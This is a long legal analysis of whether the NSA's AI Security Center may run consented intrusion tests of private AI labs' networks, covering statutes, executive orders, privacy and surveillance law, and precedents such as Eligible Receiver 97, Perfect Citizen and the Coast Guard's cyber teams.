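General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in 2023. The center would combine the agency's AI security work and help provide national security systems and defence contractors with more secure AI, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. The NSA was already responsible for both or served them as customers.

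Congress gave the center a basis in law at the end of 2024, in section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025. The section requires the center to write guidance on stopping attacks that manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and to promote the secure use of AI among defence contractors and the managers of national security systems. It also lets the center perform other functions that the NSA's director considers appropriate.

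Read literally, that item could cover almost anything, including intrusion tests. But a director who used it to start a programme of break-ins at private companies would be relying on the section's vaguest words for its most intrusive activity, and courts usually read such a phrase in light of the specific items before it, which here concern guidance and advice.

The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) provides a better argument. Section 6601, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the center to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. In preparing the guidance, the NSA's director must:

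- identify weaknesses in advanced AI technologies, especially those that a foreign state could use for theft or sabotage;
- identify the parts of the supply chain and the development process that would help a foreign state if it got into them;
- identify ways to detect such attacks, respond to them and recover.

The director may work "on a voluntary basis" with private companies on the security of models, and may provide computing resources for the purpose.

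An NSA lawyer could build a respectable case for such testing from these words. Suppose the center wants to know whether an intruder with one engineer's password can usually get from a lab's office network to its training machines. A test would show whether the two are separated in practice as well as in the lab's diagrams. If the lab agreed, the testers would be identifying a weakness, as the act requires, in voluntary collaboration with a private company. The center could include the finding in its guidance without naming the lab, and an auditor could see how the expense served the purpose Congress set.

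An opposing lawyer would reply that Congress asked only for a document. The NSA could identify weaknesses by interviewing labs' security staff, studying past break-ins or attacking a copy of a lab's network in the NSA's own buildings. The only form of collaboration the section names is providing computing resources, which is far less intrusive than sending in hackers. "Artificial intelligence technologies" might also mean just models and the software around them, although the section's references to theft and the development process suggest a broader meaning.

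Section 6601 probably supports a small number of tests whose main purpose is research. The center might learn a good deal from testing three labs with differently built networks, but it would learn much less from a fourth visit to the same lab. A return visit to check a lab's repairs would mainly benefit the lab. The quarterly exercises that Nevo wants would therefore need a different legal basis.

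Research tests would also change what the lab got in return. The act requires the director to publish classified or unclassified guidance, but not to give the participating company a private report. A lab's test agreement should entitle it to one, with enough time to fix the flaws before the center shares what it learned.

The NSA's spying role creates a further difficulty, because the team might discover an unknown flaw in software used by both the lab and thousands of other organisations, including foreign governments on which the NSA spies. The agency's defensive staff would want the maker to fix the flaw, while its hackers might want to keep it secret and exploit it. Several government agencies decide together whether to disclose such flaws, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization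 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that section 710 of the bill would require the NSA's director to evaluate whether the process is good enough at identifying weaknesses in AI. In the meantime, a lab would want the NSA to promise in the test agreement to report every flaw the team finds.

### The June 2026 order and memorandum

Executive Order 14409, the June order on AI, gives the NSA two kinds of work with private AI companies, neither of which requires it to enter their networks. The first is assessing models' hacking ability. The NSA can often test a model without the developer's help because the public can use it through the company's service, and Breaking Defense noted that the developer might not learn the result. The NSA can't test a private network the same way, because entering it without the lab's permission would be breaking in.

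The second is a clearinghouse for software flaws. In the order, the White House told the Treasury to form it with the NSA, CISA and other officials, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates "scanning for software vulnerabilities", confirms the flaws it finds and helps distribute repairs. The rest of the provision is about finding and fixing flaws in software, and scanning a program for errors doesn't require breaking into a company that uses it, so the word "scanning" is weak evidence of permission to probe a lab's network.

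Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. Funding for an intrusion test is even less certain, because the order expressly requires the clearinghouse but never mentions such a test.

NSPM-11 comes closer to the subject by referring to "joint AI red-team exercises", which the Congressional Research Service paraphrases as joint testing. The memorandum also suggests giving AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors already receive, so the president evidently wanted the NSA to deal with labs that do no defence work.

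The memorandum's wording suggests that its drafters didn't think the NSA director's power over national security systems extended to the labs. It tells the director to help set up data exchanges and basic security practices for the national security agencies "under his National Manager authorities". The paragraph on partnerships with companies omits those words and has the director work through the AI Security Center instead. If so, the NSA's lawyers would have to rely mainly on the center's own functions, and among those section 6601 is the most helpful.

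The memorandum set a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October, to develop the partnerships. On 8 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA was working with AI companies and that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. If it did ask, labs might feel less comfortable refusing a later offer of an intrusion test.

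### The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill

Two sections of S. 4615 would add to the center's work with private companies. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats to AI. A company would be eligible only if it developed, deployed or operated AI models or important supporting infrastructure, and provided those services to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. A lab that sold only to the public couldn't take part, however valuable its weights were. The bill also requires a participant to be a "United States citizen", a term usually used for individuals, but the committee's report makes clear that the programme is for frontier AI developers.

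Under the bill, the NSA could tell a participating lab that foreign hackers had probably got into its network, and give it the technical signs to look for. But the bill limits the sharing arrangements to "the dissemination of intelligence and threat information", and they may not set security standards. They would give the NSA no basis for entering the network to look for the hackers, let alone for imitating them in a test.

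A court would be unlikely to read the criteria for joining as authority for the NSA to break into a company's systems. The director could consider a company's "cybersecurity and information security maturity", and an intrusion test would be one way to measure it, but the NSA could measure it just as well from a private auditor's report.

The pilot could still make commercial tests more realistic, since the NSA's knowledge of how Chinese units work is one of the main reasons for wanting government testers. But the bill would bar participants from disclosing the intelligence they received to anyone outside the intelligence community who wasn't eligible for the programme, unless the NSA's director expressly agreed. A lab would therefore need the director's permission to share it with a hired testing firm that had no qualifying AI business of its own. With that permission, a commercial team could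 imitate a particular foreign unit, and the lab would have less need for NSA staff.

Section 704 would have the center offer companies and academics subsidised access to a research test-bed, a secure computing facility for experiments. Researchers could use it to examine other companies' unreleased models with those companies' consent. The NSA would then share advice based on the results, which the companies would not have to follow. This would test the models but not the defences of the companies' own networks, because the companies would bring their models to the NSA's facility.

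The bill's drafting is careless in places. Section 704 would require the center to use computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in 2025. Its instructions for renumbering the center's functions also don't account for the paragraph that section 6601 had added five months earlier, so two paragraphs would have the same number. The exact wording of these sections is therefore not a sound basis for firm conclusions about the NSA's powers.

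The committee sent S. 4615 to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. A House bill would have put the AI Security Center into permanent law and expanded it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the annual defence bill on 8 December, Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes an intelligence act as its Division F. Congress still had to pass the bill, and Division F, not the Senate committee's version, will determine what the center may do in 2027.

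### Reading a law that doesn't mention tests

Sections 6504 and 6601, Executive Order 14409, and the two AI sections of S. 4615 do not mention intrusion tests of a company's network. Only the undefined "red-team exercises" in NSPM-11 might include them.

The NSA needs legal authority to act, but Congress rarely lists every technique an agency may use. If the NSA must identify weaknesses in AI, it may reasonably choose among several ways of finding them. The lack of any mention of testing therefore doesn't prevent a test that clearly serves the guidance, but it leaves the NSA without support for a test that doesn't.

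Congress first had the center give guidance and advice, then added guidance against theft, and the Senate committee has now proposed the pilot and the test-bed. Opponents can argue that these additions would have been largely unnecessary if the director could already do anything that seemed appropriate. Supporters can answer that section 6601 made the guidance a duty, whereas the catch-all item only gives the director a choice, and that a committee's bill is poor evidence of what earlier Congresses meant.

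Congress's language on model weights lends support to the opponents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which records an agreement between the Senate and House committees, urges intelligence agencies to evaluate the weights and training data of AI systems they are considering buying. It doesn't urge them to check whether the companies could protect those weights from theft.

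Some of the relevant law may also be secret. The 2026 intelligence act has a classified spending schedule with the force of law, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by early September. Congress could have used the schedule to approve money for tests, and the president could have used the annex to explain what the exercises involve. But the annex couldn't give the NSA a power that Congress had withheld, and a budget line might leave the lab's lawyers unsure what it allowed.

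Before signing a test agreement, a lab could ask the NSA's general counsel to name the provision that authorizes the work. If the answer is classified, a lawyer with a security clearance could read it for the lab. If the answer is section 6601, the lab should expect a limited research project. If it is section 2.6 of Executive Order 12333, the lab should expect CISA to be in charge and should ask to see CISA's request.

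## Limits on what testers may collect, keep and report

Even if a provision authorized the NSA's test, the testers would have to follow special rules on information about US persons. At an AI lab, those rules could cover most of what the testers saw, including the weaknesses they were looking for.

### Who counts as a US person

Section 3.5(k) of the Department of Defense's text of *Executive Order 12333* defines a US person as a citizen, a foreigner whom the agency knows to be a permanent resident, an association made up substantially of such people, or a company incorporated in the United States. A company loses this status if a foreign government directs and controls it, but not because it has foreign investors. A lab incorporated in Delaware is therefore a US person, but a subsidiary it incorporates in London isn't.

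Many AI researchers are foreigners on work visas, who fall outside the definition of a US person. But the Pentagon's manual 5240.01, which implements the order for military intelligence agencies, presumes that anyone in the United States is a US person unless the agency has specific information to the contrary. So a user who writes to the model from Ohio is presumed to be a US person, and one who writes from Brazil is presumed not to be, unless the agency learns otherwise. NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces the manual with notes for NSA staff.

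The manual protects information that is reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, alone or in combination with other information. This can include names, internet addresses, and conversations in which an unnamed user mentions her job, town and illness. A report on how the testers got past a named lab's defences is also information about a US person, because the lab itself counts as one.

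### Whether the intelligence rules apply to a test

The manual governs intelligence activities, meaning work on foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and a security test done for CISA is arguably neither. When the defense secretary specifically authorizes the NSA to do other work, the agency follows the Pentagon's rules for non-intelligence organizations instead. The manual's examples of such other work include support for civil authorities, such as "environmental and security vulnerability studies".

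A government lawyer could argue that an intrusion test is a security vulnerability study. But the phrase appears in a list with humanitarian aid and disaster relief, so its drafters may have meant studies of hazards such as floods and damaged bridges. Section 2.3 of the executive order lets intelligence agencies handle information about US persons only under approved procedures, and it states no exception for security tests. A cautious NSA lawyer would probably follow the manual anyway.

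The manual binds the rest of the Defense Department, including Cyber Command, only during intelligence activities. Two members of the joint team could therefore open the same file under different rules. The lab can avoid this by having both agencies sign a test agreement with one set of rules at least as strict as the manual's.

### Searches and the word "unconsented"

Section 2.4 of the order requires intelligence agencies to use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States. It also bars all of them except the FBI from conducting "unconsented physical searches" there, with two narrow exceptions. Military counterintelligence units may search military personnel, and the CIA may search foreigners' belongings that it already lawfully holds.

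The manual's definition of a physical search includes intruding on someone's property to get stored electronic data, if the police would need a warrant to do the same. Breaking into a lab's storage server to read its files could therefore be a physical search even if the tester does it remotely. The NSA's annotated copy of the manual lists physical searches among the techniques the agency isn't authorized to use.

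The legality of the test therefore depends heavily on the word "unconsented". Police with valid consent don't need a warrant, so an invited test falls outside the manual's definition. The order doesn't specify whose consent counts. The lab's consent obviously counts for its own source code, but whose consent counts for a user's conversation depends on constitutional law.

Some of the order's other limits don't mention consent. Agencies other than the FBI may not carry out physical surveillance of US persons in the United States, except mainly of their own employees, contractors and job applicants. If the order applied to the test, the lab's agreement alone wouldn't let the NSA's testers follow an engineer to learn where she leaves her access badge, as a foreign spy might. The lab could hire a private firm to do this, but section 2.12 bars the NSA from asking anyone to do what the order forbids.

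Posing as a new employee is easier. Section 2.9 generally bars people working for an intelligence agency from joining an American organisation without disclosing whom they work for, but the manual lets them disclose this to one of the organisation's executive officers. A new systems administrator could therefore tell the lab's chief executive that he works for the NSA without telling the security staff, so the test would still surprise them.

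### Consent under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It applies to the NSA and Cyber Command, but generally not to a private testing firm working only for the lab. Voluntary consent is one of the exceptions to the warrant requirement.

Consent covers only what a reasonable person would have understood it to cover. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver let a police officer search his car after the officer said he was looking for drugs. The Supreme Court held that the officer could open a paper bag on the floor, since people carry drugs in containers, but suggested that prying open a locked briefcase would have been different. If a lab asks testers to find out whether an intruder could reach its users' conversations, the testers can reasonably open the folder of conversations to confirm access, but not read through it at length.

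One person can sometimes consent to a search for another. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court held that someone who shares the use and control of a place can let the police search it. But in *Stoner v. California* (1964), it held that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a search of a guest's room, even though the clerk had a key and the hotel's cleaners could go in.

An AI lab arguably shares the use of its users' conversations, and so resembles the housemate, if its terms let staff read the conversations to investigate abuse and let the lab train new models on them. It is closer to the clerk if it has promised a hospital that nobody at the lab will look at the hospital's data. The lab may therefore be able to consent for some users but not for others whose conversations are on the same server.

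A company's power to consent to searches of work computers is clearer. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company could consent to a search of an employee's office computer, which the company owned and monitored.

### The EINSTEIN opinions

Government lawyers addressed a related problem in 2009, when Homeland Security was installing EINSTEIN 2.0. The system copied the internet traffic of participating civilian agencies, scanned the copy for known malicious code, stored any traffic that matched and promptly deleted the rest. The White House asked whether the system was legal because the traffic included private citizens' emails to federal employees.

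The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009) concluded that this use was lawful, largely because employees had to accept a notice when they logged on. The model notice said they had "no reasonable expectation of privacy" on the system and that the government could monitor, intercept and search anything on it for any lawful purpose. The opinion relied on cases where courts found that similar notices removed employees' right to expect privacy at work.

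The people who wrote to those employees had never seen the notice. Under the opinion, though, anyone who sends a message takes the risk that the recipient has agreed to let the government read it. This applied even to someone who wrote to a private email account without knowing that its owner worked for the government and would open the message at the office.

An AI lab could use the same method with its staff, with a log-on notice telling engineers that authorized testers, including government testers, might read what they stored or sent. The lab would need each engineer's agreement, because the Office of Legal Counsel thought an agency couldn't consent on its employees' behalf to the interception of their messages. An ordinary company notice that "we may monitor this system" might not be enough, since an engineer would reasonably take "we" to mean only the company.

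Managers would also have to avoid contradicting the notice. The opinion cited a Ninth Circuit case about a California police officer whose superiors had told him informally that they wouldn't read the messages on his work pager. The court held that he could expect privacy despite the written policy. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2010 because it found the search reasonable, without deciding whether the officer could expect privacy.

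The argument starts plausibly when applied to customers. A user who types a question to the model sends it to the lab, which has agreed to give the NSA access. Under the 2009 reasoning, the user took the risk that the lab would share the question with the NSA.

But courts have since become less willing to say that people give up their privacy when they give information to a company. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that customers can expect privacy in emails stored with their provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Neither case involved a security test or a chatbot, but people tell chatbots things at least as private as what they write in emails.

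If the lab's privacy policy promises to give conversations to the government only under a court order, that undercuts any claim that users accepted the risk. The lab could change the policy before the test to mention government security testers. Under the manual, a published policy can create implied consent if the agency's lawyers find it adequate, but a court might find a sentence deep in a long document inadequate.

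The Office of Legal Counsel also argued that EINSTEIN would be reasonable even if it counted as a search, because the government was protecting its own networks and a machine scanned only for malicious code, much as an airport metal detector scans for weapons. Neither reason applies well to an AI lab, where the network is private and a human tester can read a user's account of her divorce.

The office confirmed its conclusions that August, under a new administration, in *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009). It added that stricter state wiretap laws couldn't bind federal agents running the system, because those laws would obstruct Congress's goals. An NSA tester accused of breaking California's law on recorded calls might try the same argument, but she would have to show what Congress wanted the test to achieve.

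### Foreign-intelligence surveillance law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) makes it a felony for officials to conduct "electronic surveillance" in the United States without legal authority. The act defines the term in four ways, and a test could come within any of them:

- Intercepting the messages of a particular, known US person in the country, by targeting that person.
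- Intercepting, in the United States, a message to or from someone in the country while a common carrier's line is carrying it, "without the consent of any party thereto".
- Intentionally intercepting a radio message when the sender and all the intended recipients are in the country.
- Installing or using a device in the country to monitor for information in some other way.

Only the second definition expressly mentions consent, and CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code still had that wording in January 2026. The other three apply only where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant, so they usually don't cover an activity done with valid consent either.

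If the team taps the line that connects the lab to the internet, the second definition could apply, but the lab is a party to the messages users send to its model and can consent to their collection, as it can under the Wiretap Act. A program that collects passwords inside the lab's network probably implicates the fourth definition, because the lab isn't a common carrier. Capturing traffic from the office Wi-Fi implicates the third, since Wi-Fi is radio. In both cases the team would depend on the notice the engineers accepted, and a visitor using the guest Wi-Fi might not have accepted one.

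Under the manual, staff who need to practise with surveillance equipment should use sources such as laboratory signals, public broadcasts or messages whose sender or recipient has agreed. They should use other people's private messages only if those sources aren't practical. A lab that gives testers invented customers to look for would be following the same approach.

### An older kind of security survey

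The manual already lets the NSA look for weaknesses at private companies in one situation. With the director's written approval, the agency may survey the transmission facilities of telephone companies, "other private commercial entities" and government bodies to see whether foreign intelligence services could intercept their signals. It must get permission from the person in charge of the facility when practicable.

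This rule is the closest thing in the manual to a precedent for the intrusion test. It has the same purpose, since the NSA takes the position of a foreign spy to find out what the spy could get. It also shows that the Defense Department and the Attorney General, who both approved the manual, saw nothing improper in the NSA doing this for a private business.

The survey is much less intrusive. The manual defines it as capturing and analysing radio signals, which doesn't involve entering anyone's computer. The surveyors may not acquire the content of any private message, and "content" here includes the fact that the message exists. Their reports may identify US persons only to show which facilities are vulnerable and who uses them.

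Sweeps for hidden listening devices are another precedent. Approved teams may sweep a building with the permission of the official in charge, and their equipment may pick up conversations of people who haven't consented if asking them isn't reasonable. The team must keep the search as short and limited as the job allows. When the sweep counts as electronic surveillance under FISA, the team may not target any particular person's communications. It may use what it picks up only to protect against unauthorized surveillance or enforce the laws against it, and must then destroy the information.

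A supporter of testing could argue that an intrusion test with similar limits would only modestly extend these practices. The limits would be easy to adapt, since testers could prove they had reached a folder of conversations by recording its name and size without opening the files. But the precedents would give little support to a test in which the NSA read real users' messages.

### A tester sees signs of a crime

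In the running example, an NSA tester reaches a server that holds users' conversations. She opens one file to check that the data is readable and takes a screenshot as proof. The file contains a conversation in which a user who appears to live in Ohio asks the model how to hide money he stole from his employer.

If she had only looked, she might not have "collected" anything under the manual, because its definition excludes information in an outside repository that an employee simply views and doesn't copy, save or use. Her screenshot is a copy, so that exclusion doesn't apply. The collection is "incidental" because she wasn't looking for information about this man. It would still be incidental if she had expected to come across information like it.

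She should then stop reading. If she searched the server for the man's other conversations, she would be deliberately collecting information about a US person, and neither a theft in Ohio nor a security test gives the NSA a reason to do that. The search would also go beyond what the lab consented to, and a Cyber Command colleague who joined her might breach the limits on military involvement in law enforcement.

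Whether the NSA must report someone whom a tester finds stealing depends on the crime. Section 1.6(b) of Executive Order 12333 requires the head of an intelligence agency to report any possible federal crime by the agency's own employees to the Attorney General. For everyone else, the duty covers only possible federal crimes specified in procedures agreed with the Attorney General. The NSA's procedures are in a memorandum that the Defense and Justice departments signed in 1995. The tester's job is to tell the agency's lawyers, who would check whether the theft is a federal crime and whether the procedures list it.

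If the NSA has to report the theft, it may keep the information it needs for the report. Otherwise, the manual gives it little reason to keep the man's name. The agency must generally delete information about US persons unless it meets the standard for permanent retention, which usually means that an authorized intelligence mission needs it. The test report can still include the finding that an intruder could read stored conversations, with the screenshot blacked out or replaced by a note of the file's location.

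The NSA may keep incidentally collected information for up to five years while it decides whether to retain it permanently, and the director can extend that by up to five more. If the server were in Ireland, the first period could be as long as 25 years, with extra legal conditions for some communications held beyond five. Labs would not want to defend such long retention to their users, so the test agreement should require deletion within days.

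If the man had written that he planned to kill his wife on Saturday, the NSA could warn the local police, because the manual allows it to share information to protect someone's safety. If he instead appeared to be an engineer at the lab passing secrets to Chinese intelligence, the information would count as counterintelligence, and the NSA could probably keep it permanently.

The tester might also want to send the screenshot to a Cyber Command colleague who is writing the team's report. The manual treats this as sharing outside the agency. She may do it if she reasonably believes the colleague needs the information for lawful work, but she should leave out the user's identity where the point is clear without it. The colleague doesn't need to know who the user is to explain that the server was badly protected.

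The lab should take the same care with information about itself. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the NSA could send its list of the lab's weaknesses to any federal agency that needed it for its work, which might include a future regulator. Mitch and colleagues found that labs worry about this kind of sharing. A clause naming the permitted recipients would address much of that worry.

### The civil-liberties objection

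Civil-liberties groups could accept everything in this account and still object to the test. An agency whose job is to collect intelligence would have access to a database of millions of Americans' private thoughts, and its rules would let it keep anything that turned out to have intelligence value. This could happen even if everyone were honest about the test's purpose. The ACLU opposed the 2012 information-sharing bill because of a similar fear.

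EINSTEIN scanned only traffic to and from government networks, but it still raised Fourth Amendment concerns. The Benton Institute's *DHS Network Monitoring* reports that the Congressional Research Service warned the monitoring could be an unreasonable search, though it thought the government had strong arguments in its defense. Those arguments would be weaker for a test at a private company.

Under the Department of Defense's 2016 manual, the NSA must limit access to information about US persons to trained employees who need it, take reasonable steps to audit their searches, and record its reasons for keeping the information. It may not collect such information solely to monitor political speech or other activity the First Amendment protects. A collection that raises special concerns because of its size or sensitivity needs approval from the director or a delegate, who must notify the Pentagon's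 senior intelligence oversight official. A server full of conversations would surely raise such concerns. When the manual came out, the department quoted Michael Mahar, who then held the oversight post, as saying that its rules let intelligence units do their work "while safeguarding legal rights" guaranteed to all US persons.

The safeguards are real, but nearly everyone who enforces them works for the government, and much of their work is hidden from the public. Both the executive order and the manual state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. The man in Ohio couldn't sue the NSA under either one for keeping his conversation longer than the manual allows, and he would probably never find out that it had. He might have a claim under the Constitution or a statute such as the Wiretap Act, but he would first have to learn that a tester had opened the file.

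The lab is better able to check because its own systems can record every file the testers open or copy. It can compare that record with what the NSA reports and later certifies it has deleted. The test agreement could also ban any use of users' conversations for intelligence, except in cases of threats to life or crimes the agency must report. If the NSA refused to accept that clause, the lab would have good reason to doubt that the agency wanted only to test the lab's security.

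## What agencies have already done with private firms

The NSA and the military have worked with private companies on security for decades, and that history provides a rough check on the four views. Past tests show what government lawyers were willing to approve, and whether the testers relied on a contract, a statute or just the company's consent. They can't prove that a new test would be legal, because perhaps nobody challenged them.

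### Eligible Receiver 97

Banerjee and Aarne cite the June 1997 Eligible Receiver exercise as their precedent for government tests of AI labs, but it is weaker than they suggest. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the Eligible Receiver series to test how the Defense Department handled a crisis. In the 1997 exercise, an NSA red team of about 30 people played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force the United States to change its policies. The team used ordinary equipment and hacking tools from the internet, and the defenders had no warning.

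The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified set of briefing slides, divides the hacking into two phases. The first was an attack on power and telephone systems in and around cities such as Chicago, Detroit and Los Angeles, "simulated, but based on assessed vulnerabilities". The second was a real attack on the Defense Department's computers. The team got into many of them, changed and removed data, and interrupted email and phone service. The exercise also included hostage-taking and a ship hijacking, according to Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018).

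Ellie Padgett, an NSA official whose office supplied the red team, explained part of the first phase to a congressional audience in 1998. *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998) reported that the team scripted an internet message warning of a problem with the 911 emergency number. The idea was that worried people would overload 911 by calling to check. The team could write that script without touching a phone company's computers.

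The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* made a more dramatic claim in 1999, that the team "secretly penetrated computers that control electrical grids" in several major cities. But the same article reports that the ground rules allowed attacks only on unclassified government systems, which would have ruled out private power companies. John Hamre, deputy defense secretary from 1997 to 1999, later guessed in a Frontline interview, *John Hamre* (2003), that the team had only "laid out a theoretical argument" about the power grid. The slides and Padgett's account are better evidence than the newspaper article because they come from the organisations that ran the exercise.

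The slides don't explain why the team only simulated the attack on the utilities, though the lessons learned include the line "Many legal questions must be addressed". Lack of consent is a likely reason. The utilities weren't included, according to Sobczak (2015), in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, so their owners hadn't agreed to a break-in, and the Pentagon couldn't agree for them. Safety would also have been a good reason not to disable a real emergency number.

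The NSA's director, Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, defended the legality of the real attack, telling senators that the red team had penetrated the Defense Department's networks while "operating consistent with the statutes and regulations of the Nation", according to *Cyber Attack* (1998), a hearing record from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. He didn't claim that the team could lawfully have done the same to a power company.

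In February 1998, hackers got into military systems by routing their attack through places such as Harvard and the United Arab Emirates. The committee's chairman said at the hearing that investigators needed search warrants in several places to follow the trail. It led to two 16-year-old boys in California. If investigators needed warrants during what looked like an attack on the United States, the Pentagon could hardly have entered the same computers for an exercise.

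Eligible Receiver is a good precedent for letting the NSA test the government's own networks, but such tests were already routine. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told the same hearing that a Defense Department organisation had made 38,000 test attacks in 1995, and that 65 percent of them succeeded. The more useful lesson for an AI lab may be how disruptive a test can be, especially if the lab is in the middle of training a model. Sobczak reported that the agency running the Pentagon's networks took months to restore its systems fully after the exercise.

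### Perfect Citizen

By 2010 the NSA was paying more attention to private infrastructure. Through its Perfect Citizen programme, it was looking for signs of attacks on privately owned systems, such as electrical stations and financial organisations, according to Washingtonian's *Electric Spies* (2010).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center later obtained documents about the programme under the Freedom of Information Act. The NSA had given the defence contractor Raytheon a five-year contract worth up to $91 million, according to Dark Reading's *Documents Detail NSA's Perfect Citizen Cybersecurity Work*. The planned staff included penetration testers. The NSA had removed more than half of the 188 pages, so the public learned little about what the testers were supposed to attack.

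The penetration testers could have tested control equipment in a laboratory, so employing them doesn't prove that the NSA broke into a working power company. The contract also doesn't show that the NSA had authority over utilities. It was between the NSA and Raytheon, and neither could use it to give the other permission to enter a third company's network. The NSA would still have needed the utility's consent and a mission of its own.

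Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, told Washingtonian how officials thought they had solved the mission problem. The NSA would work with another Pentagon agency, which had statutory authority to protect military networks, and with the Department of Homeland Security. Officials believed that only Homeland Security could legally work with American utilities on their cyber defences. The NSA could then say that it was only coordinating with agencies that could protect the utilities, not protecting them itself.

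This supports the narrower reading of the law, under which the NSA needs another agency's request or authority. McConnell and his colleagues evidently didn't think a willing utility was enough. But "coordinating" could mean that Homeland Security chooses the company, sets the limits and borrows two NSA specialists, or that the NSA does everything and Homeland Security only signs a letter. A court or an auditor might accept the first arrangement and see the second as a way round the law.

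### Defence contractors

Some companies hold the Pentagon's secrets, which gives it a simpler reason to test them. Defence contractors can get the free government tests that Mitch and colleagues describe, but only if they agree to them.

The Pentagon often helps companies without trying to break into their networks. Its Cyber Crime Center, known as DC3, was founded in 1998 and is part of the Department of the Air Force. DC3's *Annual Report 2025* describes work in digital forensics, training, cyber analysis and sharing information about vulnerabilities. DC3 might warn a contractor about a flaw in its software without the contractor letting anyone attack its network, so the number of companies DC3 helps would not reliably indicate how many have had an intrusion test.

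Congress has shown more interest in the red teams that test the military's own equipment. Section 1507 of the 2026 defence act stops the Pentagon from cutting or merging NSA-certified red teams used in operational testing unless it first justifies the change to Congress, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025). Operational testing checks whether a system works under realistic conditions before troops depend on it. A contractor's product may undergo such a test because the military is buying it, but that reason doesn't apply to an AI lab that sells nothing to the military.

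The House version of the 2026 defence bill included a section authorizing the NSA to support cybersecurity operations for defence contractors and critical infrastructure, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Akin Gump's summary of the Pentagon provisions in the compromise bill lists no equivalent section. People who want Congress to act first could cite the House section as a sign that existing law was unclear, although its sponsors may only have wanted to encourage work that the NSA could already do.

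### The Coast Guard at ports and shipping firms

The Coast Guard is the clearest example of a military service that breaks into companies' networks at their request. It has its own Cyber Command, separate from the joint US Cyber Command at Fort Meade, and formed its first Cyber Protection Teams in 2021. The teams offer free help to ports, shipping firms and other organisations in the maritime transport system.

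GAO (2025), the government's audit office, counted 60 assessments by the teams between January 2021 and September 2024. These include penetration tests, in which the team imitates attackers and shows how they could get from initial access to control of the whole network. The teams also made 21 searches for hidden intruders and responded to 9 incidents. In New York they assessed a port authority, a bridge authority and some of the larger ferry systems, all at the owners' request.

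Coast Guard teams completed a record 42 missions with industry partners in 2024, according to the U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment 2024*. The report's map shows 24 assessments, 11 hunts for intruders, 5 incident responses and 2 advisory missions. Phishing for information helped the teams gain initial access on 53 percent of missions, and they found default passwords in use at 71 percent of organisations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* also gives 42 operations for the following year's report, but the repeated figure may be a mistake. In 2025, seven of the missions were against networks protected by AI security tools, according to the U.S. Coast Guard.

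The Coast Guard has a better legal position than the joint Cyber Command for three reasons. It is an armed force, but in peacetime it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. It has its own law enforcement powers and is outside the Posse Comitatus Act. Most importantly, Congress has given it a role in regulating these companies' security. Under the Maritime Transportation Security Act, owners of ports and ships must address cyber risks in their security plans, which the Coast Guard reviews and approves.

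The maritime act's cybersecurity clause, section 70103(c)(3)(C)(v) of Title 46, doesn't mention penetration tests. This supports the view that the NSA could test labs under section 6601, because it suggests that a law can support testing without describing it. But the maritime act deals directly with the security of the companies the Coast Guard tests. Under section 6601, the NSA's task is to write guidance, so an NSA lawyer would also have to show that this task includes testing a lab's network.

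Some companies turn down the Coast Guard's free tests. Owners told GAO that they worried about giving a regulator access to their networks, and the Coast Guard said that some preferred a private firm even though they would have to pay. They may worry more now, because the Coast Guard's first minimum cybersecurity rules for the industry began to take effect in July 2025, and a test could reveal a violation to the regulator. An AI lab might have similar doubts about the NSA, which decides whether the lab's models count as "covered".

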